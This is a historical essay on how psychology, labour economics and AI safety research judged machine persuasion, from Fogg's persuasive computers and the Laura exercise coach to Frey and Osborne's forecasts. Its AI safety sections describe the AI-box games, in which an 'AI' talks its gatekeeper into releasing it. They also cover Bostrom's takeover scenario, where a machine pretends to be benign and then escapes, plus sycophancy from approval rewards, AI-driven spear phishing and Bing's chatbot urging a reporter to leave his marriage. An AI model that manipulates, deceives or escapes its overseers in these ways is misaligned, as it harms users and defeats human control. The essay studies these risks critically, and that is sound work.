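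In his 2003 book *Persuasive Technology*, Fogg also argued that computers can affect people's emotions but cannot be affected by emotions themselves. A salesman pressing a widow to buy something may stop when he sees that she is close to tears, but a program feels no pity that would make it stop. Fogg thus used the authenticity claim as a reason to expect more manipulation. This is an argument, not an experimental result. Programmers could write a rule that makes software stop when a user is upset, but someone would have to think of it and be willing to lose the sale.

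### Affective computing and the exercise coach

Such a rule would need software that can tell when someone is upset. Rosalind Picard, an engineer at MIT's Media Laboratory, set out to build such software in the 1990s. Her 1997 book *Affective Computing* named the field and defined it as computing that relates to, arises from or deliberately influences emotions. A typical system detects signs of emotion in someone's face, voice or sweat, classifies them, for instance as frustration, and adjusts its response. Frey and Osborne still listed this ability as a bottleneck in 2013, after engineers had worked on it for nearly two decades.

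Picard's student Timothy Bickmore extended the work from single moments of emotion to lasting relationships. In his 2003 doctoral thesis, *Relational Agents*, he asked whether computers can do things that "actively draw people into relationships with them". He defined a relational agent as a program designed to build and maintain a long-term social and emotional relationship with its user.

Bickmore and Picard, in *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships*, tested an animated exercise coach called Laura in a study of 101 people who wanted to exercise more. One group talked almost every day for a month to a version of Laura that made small talk, offered sympathy and referred back to earlier conversations. A second group of 27 used the same coach without these social behaviours, and another 31 used a control system. The first two groups received the same exercise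 advice, so comparing them isolates the effect of the social behaviours.

Bickmore and Picard measured the bond with the Working Alliance Inventory, a questionnaire from psychotherapy research. Clients use it to rate how far they and their therapist agree on the goals of treatment and the tasks needed to reach them, and how much they like and trust each other. People with the friendly coach reported a stronger alliance than people with the plain one, and a greater desire to continue working with her after the month was over.

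The Laura trial was much better evidence than the anecdotes about ELIZA. It was controlled, lasted weeks instead of minutes, and used a measure that clinicians already trusted for relationships between people. It showed that scripted warmth can lead users to perceive empathy and feel a sense of partnership, and that both can last through a month of repeated use. The trial did not include a human coach, so it did not show whether Laura was as good as one.

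The desire to continue is the hardest result to interpret. Bickmore and Picard counted it as a success, and for an exercise programme it probably was one, since a coach can't help people who stop using it. But someone who had become emotionally dependent on Laura would also have said they wanted to continue. To distinguish dependence from benefit, the researchers would have needed to ask whether people found it hard to stop and whether they saw less of their friends, and to follow them for longer than a month.

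Bickmore's group also ran longer studies. One recruited 21 people aged 62 to 84, and half of them talked at home every day for two months to an agent that coached them on exercise. Users gradually stopped using the agents, so other studies varied what the agent did to keep people interested. Bickmore had mentioned in his thesis that in some applications, such as entertainment, the relationship is an end in itself. That describes a companion chatbot, which has no exercise plan to help judge whether the relationship is doing any good.

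### Turkle's warning

Sherry Turkle studied many of the same responses but drew the opposite conclusion from the designers. In the 1980s she had described how people project their hopes and ideas onto computers. From the late 1990s she studied children and old people with toys and robots designed to seem to need care, including the Tamagotchi, a digital pet that "dies" if its owner neglects it, and Paro, a robotic seal for nursing homes. She found that people grew attached to these machines because the machines seemed to need them. Children who had looked after a Furby, a furry talking toy, often called it "alive enough" to be a companion, whatever they thought about its biology.

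In her book *Alone Together* (2011), Turkle describes a 72-year-old woman in a nursing home whose son had broken off contact with her. The woman decided that the robot Paro was sad too. She stroked it and told it that life was hard, and in comforting it she seemed to comfort herself. This troubled Turkle because the robot understood nothing of the woman's life, and because the people around her could feel that they no longer had to listen to her.

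Turkle's warning depends on the authenticity claim, because there would be less wrong with turning to machines if they could care about people. Since they can't, she argued, a person who confides in one feels companionship while still being alone, and may come to prefer that to human company. Someone used to a robot, which is never tired or disappointed and has no needs of its own, may lose patience with friends and family. Harm to other relationships is one part of emotional dependence, and Turkle described it years before large numbers of people had chatbots to talk to.

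Reeves and Nass would have objected to the premise. They thought researchers should worry less about whether media are the same as their real counterparts and more about whether people perceive them as the same, since perception alone changes behaviour. They were probably right to focus on perception for predicting who will become attached, but it doesn't show whether the attachment is good for the person, which was Turkle's question.

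Turkle's close observation shows in detail how an attachment forms and what it means to the person, but not how common such attachments are. It also does not show whether the woman with the robot seal would otherwise have had a visitor or been alone. If she would have been alone, the robot may have been an improvement. Answering that question requires a comparison group, which Turkle did not have. Bickmore and Picard had one, but they did not ask about the harms she feared.

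### Which harms the field studied

These researchers mostly studied helpful uses of technology. Fogg's 1998 literature search found that most systems for changing people's attitudes or behaviour dealt with health, mental health or education. Researchers measured success by whether people exercised, recycled or kept using the program. According to Pacific Standard's *The Invisible, Manipulative Power of Persuasive Technology*, a 2014 review of 95 studies found that 54.7% reported positive results and another 37.9% partly positive ones, often over short periods.

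The techniques spread to industry. One of Instagram's founders had studied with Fogg, and in 2007 Fogg taught a class in which 75 students quickly built and launched Facebook apps. Some earned large sums before the course ended. Research on the risks did not grow as quickly. Bran Knowles, a Lancaster University researcher whom Pacific Standard interviewed, complained that the question of whether these techniques were manipulative had "escaped serious scrutiny within the computing community". The magazine searched the website of Fogg's laboratory for "ethics" and "manipulation" and found nothing.

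Knowles's complaint goes a little too far, because Fogg and two of his Stanford colleagues had written about deception and disclosure in the 1990s. But they proposed principles, and few people followed up with experiments. The researchers had the methods to test whether a flattering program could persuade people to make a bad purchase, or whether a warning would protect them, but the Stanford studies showed only that people gave better ratings, changed their rankings and did extra work on a colour chart.

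Researchers paid even less attention to the other two risks, emotional dependence and social engineering. Turkle had described emotional dependence, but Bickmore's trials measured how strong users' bond with the computer was, not whether it harmed them. Social engineering came up mainly as a privacy problem, in the examples of the deceptive installation program and the doll that collects secrets. Researchers could have tested it with little new equipment by running a reciprocity experiment in which the computer asked for a password instead of help with colours.

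The intent claim fits these omissions better than the capability claim, which cannot explain them. Nass, Fogg, Picard and Bickmore all worked from the premise that computers can influence people's feelings and choices, and some of them spent years increasing that influence. Researchers who define persuasion by its purpose, and whose own purposes are good, will tend to ask whether a program achieves its aim and overlook its other effects on people. This link is an inference from what the four researchers defined and measured, since none of them gave it as a reason for leaving a harm unstudied.

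The limits of computers at the time explain some of the rest. Laura's conversations were scripted, and in 2012 very few people had a program they could talk to about anything, at any hour, for years. Nobody could yet test whether people would come to depend on such a program over the long term. But short experiments on flattery, pressure and deception were possible throughout the period, and the people best equipped to run them already knew that computers could persuade.

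## Economists and policymakers treat social skills as safe from automation, 2003 to 2019

While researchers at Stanford found that a few lines of scripted text could flatter people and change their minds, labour economists listed persuasion among the things computers could not do. The economists wanted to know whether a company could replace its sales staff with computers, and an experiment in which students gave way to a computer about desert survival couldn't answer that question.

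### The task model

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), Autor, Levy and Murnane set out to explain why industries that adopted computers also employed more graduates. They broke jobs down into tasks and asked which ones a computer could do. They called a task "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit rules, and "nonroutine" if nobody, including the people who are good at it, understands the procedure well enough to write the rules down. Their example of a nonroutine task was driving through city traffic.

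"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (2003) listed persuading, selling and managing others as nonroutine tasks, along with medical diagnosis and legal writing. It classed repetitive customer service, such as a bank teller's, as routine, so dealing with the public all day was not enough to protect a job from automation.

The model behind this is a short equation for what an economy produces:

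$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta} \, L_N^{\beta}$$

Here $Q$ is output, $L_R$ is routine labour, $C$ is computers, $L_N$ is nonroutine labour, and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much nonroutine labour matters. Because $C$ is added only to $L_R$, a firm in the model can replace routine labour with computers but cannot use them to replace nonroutine labour, such as persuasion, however cheap they become.

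Cheap computers make persuasion more valuable. One more hour of nonroutine work adds $\beta\left(\frac{L_R + C}{L_N}\right)^{1-\beta}$ to output. If $\beta$ is one half and cheap computers quadruple the routine work done, $L_R + C$, an hour of selling or managing becomes worth twice as much.

Autor and his colleagues assumed that computers could not persuade and did not set out to test this. Their reason was that very few computer technologies could "form persuasive arguments", and they wrote that such tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computers. They added in a footnote that software that learns from patterns instead of following written rules had played little part so far. This careful version of the capability claim was accurate for 2003.

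"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (2003) tested how work had changed by combining American employment data from 1960 to 1998 with government ratings of what each occupation involves. By 1998 the average worker's job ranked at the 62nd percentile of the 1960 distribution for nonroutine interactive work, up from the 50th, while routine mental work had fallen to the 44th. The changes were largest in the industries that computerised fastest. These findings support the paper's model as an account of where employers moved people, but they can't show how well a computer would have sold anything, because nobody had tested one at selling.

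Another of their footnotes is more useful than their model for thinking about machine persuasion. They wrote that it is a fallacy to assume a computer must reproduce everything a worker does to take over the work. Cash machines replaced much of what bank tellers did, even though the machines didn't make polite conversation.

### Frey and Osborne's three bottlenecks

Computers soon began to do tasks that had been classed as nonroutine. In 2004 Levy and Murnane wrote that it was hard to imagine the rules for a left turn against oncoming traffic, and six years later Google announced that it had modified several cars to drive themselves. Frey and Osborne concluded that with enough data, software could find patterns where no programmer could write rules. In *The Future of Employment* they predicted that computers would soon take over legal writing and truck driving, "while persuading, for instance,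 will not". All three had been on the 2003 list of nonroutine tasks, and persuasion was one of the few that Frey and Osborne left on it.

They kept the earlier equation but redefined the part that computers cannot touch:

$$L_{NS} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( L_{PM,i} + L_{C,i} + L_{SI,i} \right)$$

$L_{NS}$, labour that is not susceptible to computerisation, is the sum of the labour that goes into perception and manipulation (such as handling irregular objects in a cluttered room), creative intelligence, and social intelligence. Frey and Osborne thought that, given enough data, computers could already do almost anything outside these three bottlenecks. The formula contains no estimates, and Frey and Osborne included social intelligence based on their own judgement, after reading the engineering literature and holding a workshop at Oxford.

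To measure social intelligence they took four ratings from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations:

- **Social perceptiveness:** noticing how other people react and understanding why.
- **Negotiation:** bringing people together and reconciling their differences.
- **Persuasion:** getting others to change their minds or behaviour.
- **Assisting and caring for others:** giving personal help, medical attention or emotional support.

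Five more ratings covered the other two bottlenecks, such as finger dexterity and originality.

Their main evidence that computers lacked social intelligence was the slow progress of affective computing and the failure of chatbots in the Loebner Prize, the yearly Turing test contest. They thought the chatbots failed because people share a great deal of common sense that is hard to put into words and therefore hard to program. They considered scanning and copying an entire human brain as a way around the problem, but thought it unlikely to work within a decade or two.

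The Loebner Prize is a poor test of persuasion because its judges were trying to catch the program out, and customers or lonely people usually aren't. O\*NET's definition of persuasion only requires that someone's mind or behaviour changes, and a simple program had changed the Stanford students' minds. But the contest was reasonable evidence for what Frey and Osborne were forecasting, which was whether computers could replace whole workers, because a program that can't follow an ordinary conversation won't be able to negotiate a contract.

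### How 70 judgements became 702 probabilities

Frey, Osborne and a group of machine learning researchers first hand-labelled the 70 occupations they felt most sure about. They labelled an occupation automatable only if they thought state-of-the-art equipment, given enough data, could do every task involved.

They then trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases from labelled examples. For each of the 70 occupations it received the nine O\*NET ratings and the label. From these it learned a function that turns any set of nine ratings into a score, $f$, and the score into a probability:

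$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f}}$$

A score of 0 means a 50% probability of automation, and a score of 4.6 means 99%. Frey and Osborne ran all 702 occupations through the classifier and counted those above 70% as high risk. These occupations made up 47% of American employment, the figure that made the study famous.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half. They repeated this a hundred times with different halves. The classifier scored 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were right, which Frey and Osborne said nobody could judge until a job had been computerised.

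The problem matters most for care work, because the experts had labelled several caring occupations as safe before the classifier saw anything.

| Occupation | Expert label | Probability of computerisation |
|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | Safe | 0.9% |
| Marriage and family therapists | Safe | 1.4% |
| Childcare workers | Safe | 8.4% |
| Personal care aides | None | 74% |
| Retail salespersons | None | 92% |
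| Waiters and waitresses | Safe | 94% |
| Cashiers | At risk | 97% |
| Telemarketers | None | 99% |

The study's estimate that family therapists have a 1.4% chance of being computerised largely reflects the expert judgements fed into its classifier. The classifier's results could also differ from those judgements, as they did for waiters.

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, asked much larger groups to classify the same 70 occupations, 37 of which Frey and Osborne's group had labelled as at risk. The median number labelled at risk was 33 among 200 AI researchers and 29 among 101 robotics experts, so specialists were, if anything, more doubtful about what machines could do. Walsh reported only totals, however, so their doubts may have been about manual dexterity and vision as much as social skills.

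### Why telemarketers came last

Frey and Osborne's classifier rated telemarketers, whom nobody had labelled by hand, the most likely of 702 occupations to be computerised, even though they persuade people for a living. It also gave high probabilities to insurance sales agents (92%), door-to-door sellers (94%) and real estate brokers (97%).

Frey and Osborne admitted that high automation-risk scores for sales jobs seemed "counterintuitive". They reasoned that telemarketers, cashiers and rental clerks deal with people but don't necessarily need much social intelligence.

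The choice of ratings probably explains part of the result. O\*NET rates most skills by how important they are to the job and by the level the job requires, and Frey and Osborne used only the level. A chief executive who talks a board into a merger needs a high level of persuasion, perhaps a few times a year. A telemarketer may spend all day persuading people but need only a modest level of the skill, because the company supplies the script. Telemarketing also requires little dexterity or originality, so none of the three bottlenecks protects it from automation. The study doesn't list each occupation's nine ratings, so readers can't see how much each one contributed.

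For anyone worried about manipulation or social engineering, the entry for telemarketers was the most important in the ranking, because fraud by phone or email is also simple persuasion done in bulk. A criminal who contacts a million people needs to convince only a few of them, so he can succeed without being skilled at reading people. Frey and Osborne wrote that computers would not take over persuasion, yet they found that computers were very likely to take over telemarketing, one of its most common forms. Their subject was employment, so they treated this as a finding about telemarketers' jobs and did not ask how automated telemarketing would affect the people receiving the calls.

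The study supports the claim that computers will not soon do the most demanding social work, which is weaker than the claim people usually take from it. Someone who remembered only that persuasion was a bottleneck would have concluded that computers would not soon persuade people, and would have seen less reason to worry about machine persuasion than the study's numbers justified.

### The rising price of social skills

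If computers were taking over everything except tasks that required social skills, those skills should have become more valuable, and Deming (2015), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, found that they had. He compared two groups of young Americans followed by government surveys, one from 1979 and the other from 1997, and found that social skills raised pay much more in the 2000s than in the mid-1980s and 1990s. In the later published version, he added that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the US labour force between 1980 and 2012, while jobs that needed mathematics but little social contact shrank by 3.3 points. Kim and Kwon (2024), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills for Labor Market Outcomes*, used the same surveys and found that most of the gain went to workers with college degrees.

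The growing importance of social skills in the labor market can easily be read as evidence about what machines can do. Deming wrote in the abstract of his working paper that "simple human interaction has proven difficult to automate". NBER's *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, a summary for a wider audience, attributed the trend to computers being "still very poor at simulating human interaction".

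But Deming measured wages and employment and did not test machines. Wages reflect what employers will pay people for a skill, given the alternatives available at the time. If a good substitute had existed, the return to social skills would probably have fallen, so the rise is some evidence that employers didn't have one before 2012. It doesn't show how close anyone was to building one, and high wages give people a reason to try.

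In Deming's model, colleagues "trade tasks" so that each can do what they are best at, and social skills make the trading easier. This explains the value of social skills in teamwork, not in persuading customers or comforting patients. A machine could be bad at teamwork and still sell insurance or keep someone company at night.

### From forecasts to policy

Frey and Osborne's method spread quickly into reports for governments and businesses. As Walsh recounts, a 2015 report for the Committee for Economic Development of Australia used a similar analysis and put 40% of Australian jobs at risk. A 2016 report by Frey and Osborne with the bank Citi put the share at 77% in China and 69% in India. Policymakers could easily conclude from such figures that young people should learn the skills that computers lacked.

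That advice about education was sensible, and would have been even if computers were only somewhat worse than people at social tasks. It also meant that policymakers encountered the claim about computers' social abilities as an answer to a question about employment. In that context, a persuasive machine is a threat to salespeople's jobs. Its effect on customers is a matter for consumer protection or security officials, and the percentage of jobs at risk doesn't help them assess it.

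The forecast also reached people who worked on AI risk more directly. In their acknowledgements, Frey and Osborne thank five researchers concerned with the long-term dangers of AI for their suggestions: Nick Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong, Daniel Dewey, Anders Sandberg and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The five evidently knew the study, but this does not mean that they agreed with it about persuasion, let alone that they ranked risks by it.

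### What AI researchers expected

AI researchers surveyed in 2016 did not expect sales jobs to be among the last to be automated, which suggests that they did not consider social tasks the hardest to automate. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the forecasts of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Their combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people in retail sales by 2031, only four years after truck driving and more than twenty years before surgery. The researchers expected their own job to take far longer, between 80 and 124 years, depending on where they had studied.

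They expected AI to match human operators at telephone banking even sooner, in about eight years. The question required it to do so "without annoying customers more than humans", which is at least a modest test of social skill.

Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to manage retail sales in 10 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take 20. Neither group thought that dealing with customers would always require a human. But retail work also includes scanning, stocking and taking payment, so the forecast is only loosely about persuasion.

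Grace and her colleagues asked about 32 milestones. Seven were about playing games, including Go, poker and Angry Birds, but none was about persuading someone, comforting someone or becoming someone's friend. They had drawn up the questions after interviewing machine learning researchers, and games are easy to ask about because they have scores. The omission may therefore reflect what the field knew how to measure more than what it thought impossible. Whatever the reason, the largest survey of the field up to then produced no forecast for the abilities on which manipulation and emotional dependence rely.

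A later round of the survey took place in the autumn of 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers to name an occupation that would be among the last to be fully automatable. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics, then science, then health care, then management. Sales was not in the top five. The health care category covers surgeons as well as nurses, so it isn't clear that respondents who chose it were thinking of empathy.

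The same survey asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Manipulation of large-scale trends in public opinion ranked second to the spread of false information, with 79% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. For dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, the figure was 73%. These results can't show what researchers would have said in 2013, and the manipulation scenario concerns influence over whole populations, not a chatbot influencing one person.

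### Frey and Osborne change their minds, partly

Ten years after their study, Frey and Osborne asked in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* whether they had underestimated the machines. They confirmed that they had treated work requiring social skills as safe from automation because chatbots were weak. In 2012 a program called Eugene Goostman had convinced a third of the judges in a Turing test that it was human by posing as a boy from Odessa with poor English. Frey and Osborne still saw this as a trick that exposed the flaws of the test.

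They argued that large language models had removed much of the bottleneck, at least online. Their new rule of thumb was that if people can do a task remotely, a machine can potentially do it too. In-person contact was still a bottleneck, since language models "don't have bodies" and people build trust face to face. They also expected companies to keep human staff for their most valuable customers, because the models still made things up.

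In 2013 Frey and Osborne said that computers could take over telemarketing because it didn't need much social intelligence. They later described how chatbots could find the words most likely to persuade a customer and do much that had "previously required human social intelligence", and cited telemarketing as a case they had foreseen. With this new explanation, the same prediction no longer supported the idea that persuasion was safe from automation.

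The reappraisal also comes close to describing two of the risks. Frey and Osborne imagine a lonely consumer in a virtual world, surrounded by artificial friends who nudge him to buy things, and call this the most plausible business model for such a world. This is manipulation through attachment, but they discuss it as a way to automate sales. They also mention that Microsoft's search chatbot tried to persuade a reporter to end his marriage. They find this concerning, and list it with invented facts and other errors as a reason companies might hesitate to rely on the technology.

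Their remaining bottleneck may well protect some jobs. A doctor who has known a patient for years could be better than any program at getting him to take his medicine. But the bottleneck gives much less protection against manipulation, dependence or fraud, because these can happen entirely through a screen.

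## AI safety research expects machine persuasion but ranks it low, 2002 to 2021

More than a decade before Frey and Osborne called persuasion a bottleneck, a few people who worried about the long-term dangers of AI were arguing that a sufficiently intelligent machine could talk anyone into anything. Their field, AI safety, tries to make AI systems do what people intend without causing unintended harm. Its best-known writers rejected the belief that only humans could persuade from early on. But they mostly thought of persuasion as something a far more capable machine would use on the way to a larger disaster, so they had little reason to study it separately.

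### The AI-box experiments

In the early 2000s, people discussing advanced AI often suggested that programmers run it on a sealed computer, with only a text channel to the outside, until they were convinced it was safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that a machine much more intelligent than its programmers would persuade them to let it out. Some people answered that it couldn't persuade them, because they could always say no.

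Yudkowsky offered to test this by playing the machine. He and a "gatekeeper" would talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours, and if the gatekeeper still refused to release the AI, Yudkowsky would pay him. Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002 with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean did so in July with $20 at stake. Both let the AI out. Yudkowsky wrote on a mailing list that the second conversation had taken about four hours.

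Yudkowsky then wrote rules for future runs. The person playing the AI could lie, but could not offer the gatekeeper anything of value in the real world, and tricking him into typing that the AI was released did not count. The gatekeeper had to keep talking, but could resist in any way he liked, even by refusing to listen to reason. Yudkowsky later played three more times, after people offered him stakes of thousands of dollars. He won once, lost twice and then stopped, because he disliked how he behaved when he was losing. In total, three of the five gatekeepers released the AI.

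The programmer Hal Finney wrote that he would never have believed two hours of talk could change such a firm commitment, and that a superintelligence should be far more persuasive. One release is enough to refute the claim that nobody could ever be persuaded.

However, the experiments are weak evidence about machines, because a human did the persuading. Someone who believed that persuasion was uniquely human could accept all five results. Finney extrapolates from Yudkowsky to a superintelligence by assuming that more intelligence makes a machine more persuasive, which that person would dispute.

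The AI-box games are not very good evidence about people either, and Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". In 2002 his policy was to play only against people who favoured AI boxes and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, a group that already took superintelligent machines seriously. The three later gatekeepers struck him as curious rather than sincerely convinced that no AI could persuade them, so the one who gave in may not have had a firm commitment to break. Nobody who gave in released anything dangerous, and the first two gatekeepers lost only $10 and $20, though the stakes in the later games were much higher. Both players also had to keep the conversation secret, so that critics could not read it and say that they would have held out. This was a reasonable way to make critics less sure of themselves, but it also prevents anyone else from checking what changed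 the gatekeepers' minds. Michael Wiik objected on the mailing list that he wasn't sure what such experiments would prove, since the AI player might lie even about following the rules. Yudkowsky replied that the gatekeeper had the final say on whether anyone had broken them.

The experiments also led the field to picture machine persuasion as a dangerous machine talking the programmer who guards it into opening the box. The harm comes after he opens it. This picture leaves out the customer who buys something he doesn't need and the lonely person who can't stop talking to a program.

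### Social manipulation as a superpower

Nick Bostrom, whom Frey and Osborne had thanked for suggestions, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary that an online reading group used, Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. One was social manipulation, which the AI could use to escape human control, win support and get people to do what it wanted. The others were strategy, hacking, technology research, making money and improving its own intelligence.

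Bostrom counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. A chatbot as persuasive as a good salesman would fall far short, even if it talked to a hundred million people. He also suggested that an AI might not start out with social skills, because a machine good enough at AI research could build them for itself. In his takeover scenario, a machine first improves its own intelligence, perhaps gaining whichever superpowers it lacks. It then makes a long-term plan, pretends to be nice and escapes if it needs to.

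In Bostrom's scenario, the machine gains social skills late and quickly, along with five other equally dangerous abilities, and the useful preparation is to make sure it has good goals. Anyone who expects this has little reason to work on persuasion separately. That conclusion follows from the scenario, although the summary does not mention Bostrom drawing it.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a superintelligent machine's advantage over people to a person's advantage over a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant's. His objection applies to social manipulation too, since people may resist even a clever argument from someone they don't trust. Finding out how far intelligence helps with persuasion would have required measuring persuasion in machines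 weaker than the ones Bostrom described.

### What the agendas of 2016 and 2018 covered

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a paper by machine learning researchers, gave the field a more practical agenda. It set aside superintelligence and proposed five problems that people could start experimenting on immediately. All five concerned accidents, meaning harm that a system causes because its designers gave it the wrong objective or made a mistake in training it. In the running example, an office-cleaning robot might knock over a vase to finish faster, or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees it.

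Amodei and colleagues concentrated on machines that act directly on the world because systems that only make recommendations to people, "such as speech systems", typically had "relatively limited potential to cause harm". A machine running an industrial process, they argued, could do damage that people had no chance to correct.

This reasoning treats the person who reads the output as a safeguard. That works for a speech recogniser that mishears a word, which is probably the kind of system meant, since elsewhere in the paper a "speech system" is one that struggles with noisy recordings. But a reader whose beliefs the program has changed is no longer an independent check on it. The sentence was a fair description of most software in 2016, but it pointed away from conversation as a source of harm.

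The paper gives some attention to influence over people. It warns that if a human hands out the rewards, a machine may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person, and it mentions in passing that designers might want a system that doesn't try to manipulate human behaviour. It also describes the mechanism behind sycophancy quite precisely. Ideally, designers would reward a cleaning robot according to how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for hours. That takes too long, so they use a quicker signal, such as whether the user seems happy on first seeing the office, and the robot learns to satisfy that signal instead. Training a chatbot on users' approval creates the same problem, with an answer to a question in place of the clean office. However, most of the paper's examples and proposed experiments involve robots and games.

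*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) looked at what criminals, terrorists and governments might do with AI over the following five years, and it covered social engineering at length. It warned that criminals might train machines to "socially engineer victims at human or superhuman levels of performance". Its 26 authors included Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who had co-written the 2016 paper less than two years earlier, so that paper's neglect of the subject probably wasn't due to disbelief.

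The report's main argument about fraud is that AI could remove the labour cost that limits targeted attacks. Mass phishing costs almost nothing per message, but very few people fall for it. Spear phishing, in which the message is written for one particular victim, works much better but takes skilled work. The attacker has to choose a target, study the target's friends and colleagues, and write something one of them might send. If AI does this work, criminals can send convincing, tailored messages to many people, and they might not even need to speak the victims' language.

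There was already some evidence for this. Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had built a fully automated system that wrote tweets tailored to a user's interests, and people often clicked the links in them, which could have been malicious. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack by criminals using AI, but expected one soon. They also thought that as the technology improved, "convincing chatbots may elicit human trust by engaging people in longer dialogues". Here the safety field considered how automated telemarketing would affect the people being called, which Frey and Osborne had not discussed.

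Brundage and colleagues also expected automation to make some people more willing to attack, by distancing them psychologically from their victims. A fraudster who has to talk to his victim may feel sorry for her, and automation removes the need to talk. A machine's lack of feeling also makes it more dangerous in Fogg's 2003 argument that a program will not relent when a customer is close to tears.

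The report also covered political persuasion, including propaganda tailored to individual voters in swing districts. But it considered only cases in which somebody uses AI, or breaks into an AI system, to undermine other people's security. It distinguished these cases from AI safety, which dealt with unintended harm. The division made sense because attacks and accidents call for different experts, but it was little help with cases like a chatbot that makes its users dependent because its developer rewarded it for keeping them talking. That case falls outside the 2018 report because nobody is attacking anyone. It counts as an accident under the 2016 definition, but the people working on accidents were mostly thinking about agents that move things around. Fogg's definition of persuasion had left out the same kind of unplanned influence twenty years before the report.

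### Kokotajlo on persuasion before general AI

In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, questioned the assumption that machine persuasion would become dangerous only with artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means roughly a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He argued that useful persuasion tools already existed, such as software that tests which version of an advert works best and feeds that choose people's news. He added that language models were improving faster than most of AI and could provide new tools. His examples included a chatbot optimised to keep its users engaged and later retrained to promote an opinion, and a "coach" that reads a person's past conversations and advises somebody else on how to persuade them.

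Kokotajlo thought that fairly small improvements in persuasion tools could matter. If a tool made a request 30% more likely to succeed, or helped an idea spread 10% faster, the groups that owned it would grow at the expense of those that didn't. He expected these groups to also use the tools on their own members to keep them loyal. Society would then become worse at noticing and solving problems, including the problem of keeping AI safe, just when it most needed that ability. On this view, persuasion could make a catastrophe more likely without directly causing it.

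The argument depends on an untested comparison between persuasion tools and people's defences against them. Kokotajlo labelled his essay speculation. He expected progress to be "gradual and slow" and defences to improve too, so public reasoning would get worse, but not massively. He gave a 5% chance that persuasion tools mattered more than AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the right goals. He thought somebody should study the subject more thoroughly than he had.

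About a year later, he was still unsure whether chatbots would ever become a big deal, and he thought the best persuasion tools were of other kinds and might always be. He expected machines to influence people, but not necessarily by befriending them.

### Barnes's estimate

Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher, worked through the question in more detail a year after Kokotajlo. Her *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) begins by saying what a persuasive machine would have to do, which makes it possible to check later whether one exists. She gave three thresholds:

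- **Highly competent persuasion.** Someone talks to a charismatic AI avatar for as long as they like, after a warning that it may lie and can produce realistic fake videos. With a probability of about 50%, they end up trusting it more than any other source of information, at least for the next few days.
- **Moderately competent persuasion, as a companion.** Someone can talk as much as they want to an AI persona tailored to them. With a probability of about 50%, after some months they have an emotional bond with it and want to continue. It affects their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, and whoever runs it fully controls which opinions it conveys.
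- **Moderately competent persuasion, as an assistant.** The AI is so reliable on everyday matters that, again with a probability of about 50%, the person prefers its advice to that of friends on questions they can't check. They let it filter their news and become locked in to the product.

The companion threshold is higher than it looks. Even if millions of people were attached to chatbots, the threshold would not be met if most of those who tried one lost interest or kept their opinions. It also requires both a bond and influence over opinions, although a person can become dependent on a companion that never discusses politics. One reader commented that the assistant threshold was more extreme than anything he expected within five years, and that cheaper censorship and better propaganda were more likely dangers.

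Barnes had several reasons to think that machines could get this far. People had felt that even ELIZA was a person, and persuading most people probably depends more on standard tactics and a show of empathy than on careful argument. Practice data would also be cheap. At $20 an hour, a developer with $100 million could pay people for five million hours of conversation, or 30 million ten-minute chats, and ask them afterwards what they believed. The participants would not need expertise, because anyone can report whether an explanation convinced them, while checking whether it is correct takes an expert.

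Barnes's main reason for doubt was evolutionary. Our ancestors gained from manipulating others and lost when others manipulated them, so natural selection should have removed most of the easy ways to do it. We should therefore not expect a short conversation with a stranger to change what people do in important matters. Barnes thought the evidence from politics supported this. Canvassing seemed to have little or no effect, and only about 5% of Americans switched their leaning between the two main parties from 2011 to 2017. Studies of propaganda had found effects of one or two percentage points of the vote.

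But this argument only covers short contact with people one has no reason to trust. Barnes expected friends and partners, who have months of someone's time and have earned their trust, to have much more influence, although she admitted that good data were hard to find. A machine could change many people's opinions without being more persuasive than a human partner, because it would have time to act as a devoted friend to every voter, which human persuaders don't. Evolution offers little protection here, because people need to trust somebody, and a companion that has been kind for six months will seem trustworthy.

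Barnes's point about time changes what an experiment has to measure. A test in which people read one message or chat for ten minutes may correctly find a small effect but still reveal little about the influence of a companion. The point also weakens the comparison in the capability claim, because a machine can be less persuasive than the best human in every conversation and still have more influence in total.

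Barnes estimated a 15% chance that highly competent persuasion would be possible, with about $100 million of extra effort, at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans. She gave each moderate kind of persuasion a 30% chance of meeting the same conditions. Someone could give a low figure because they thought persuasion was hard, or because they expected strategic AI to come too soon for persuasion to precede it by a year. Barnes called the numbers "very made-up".

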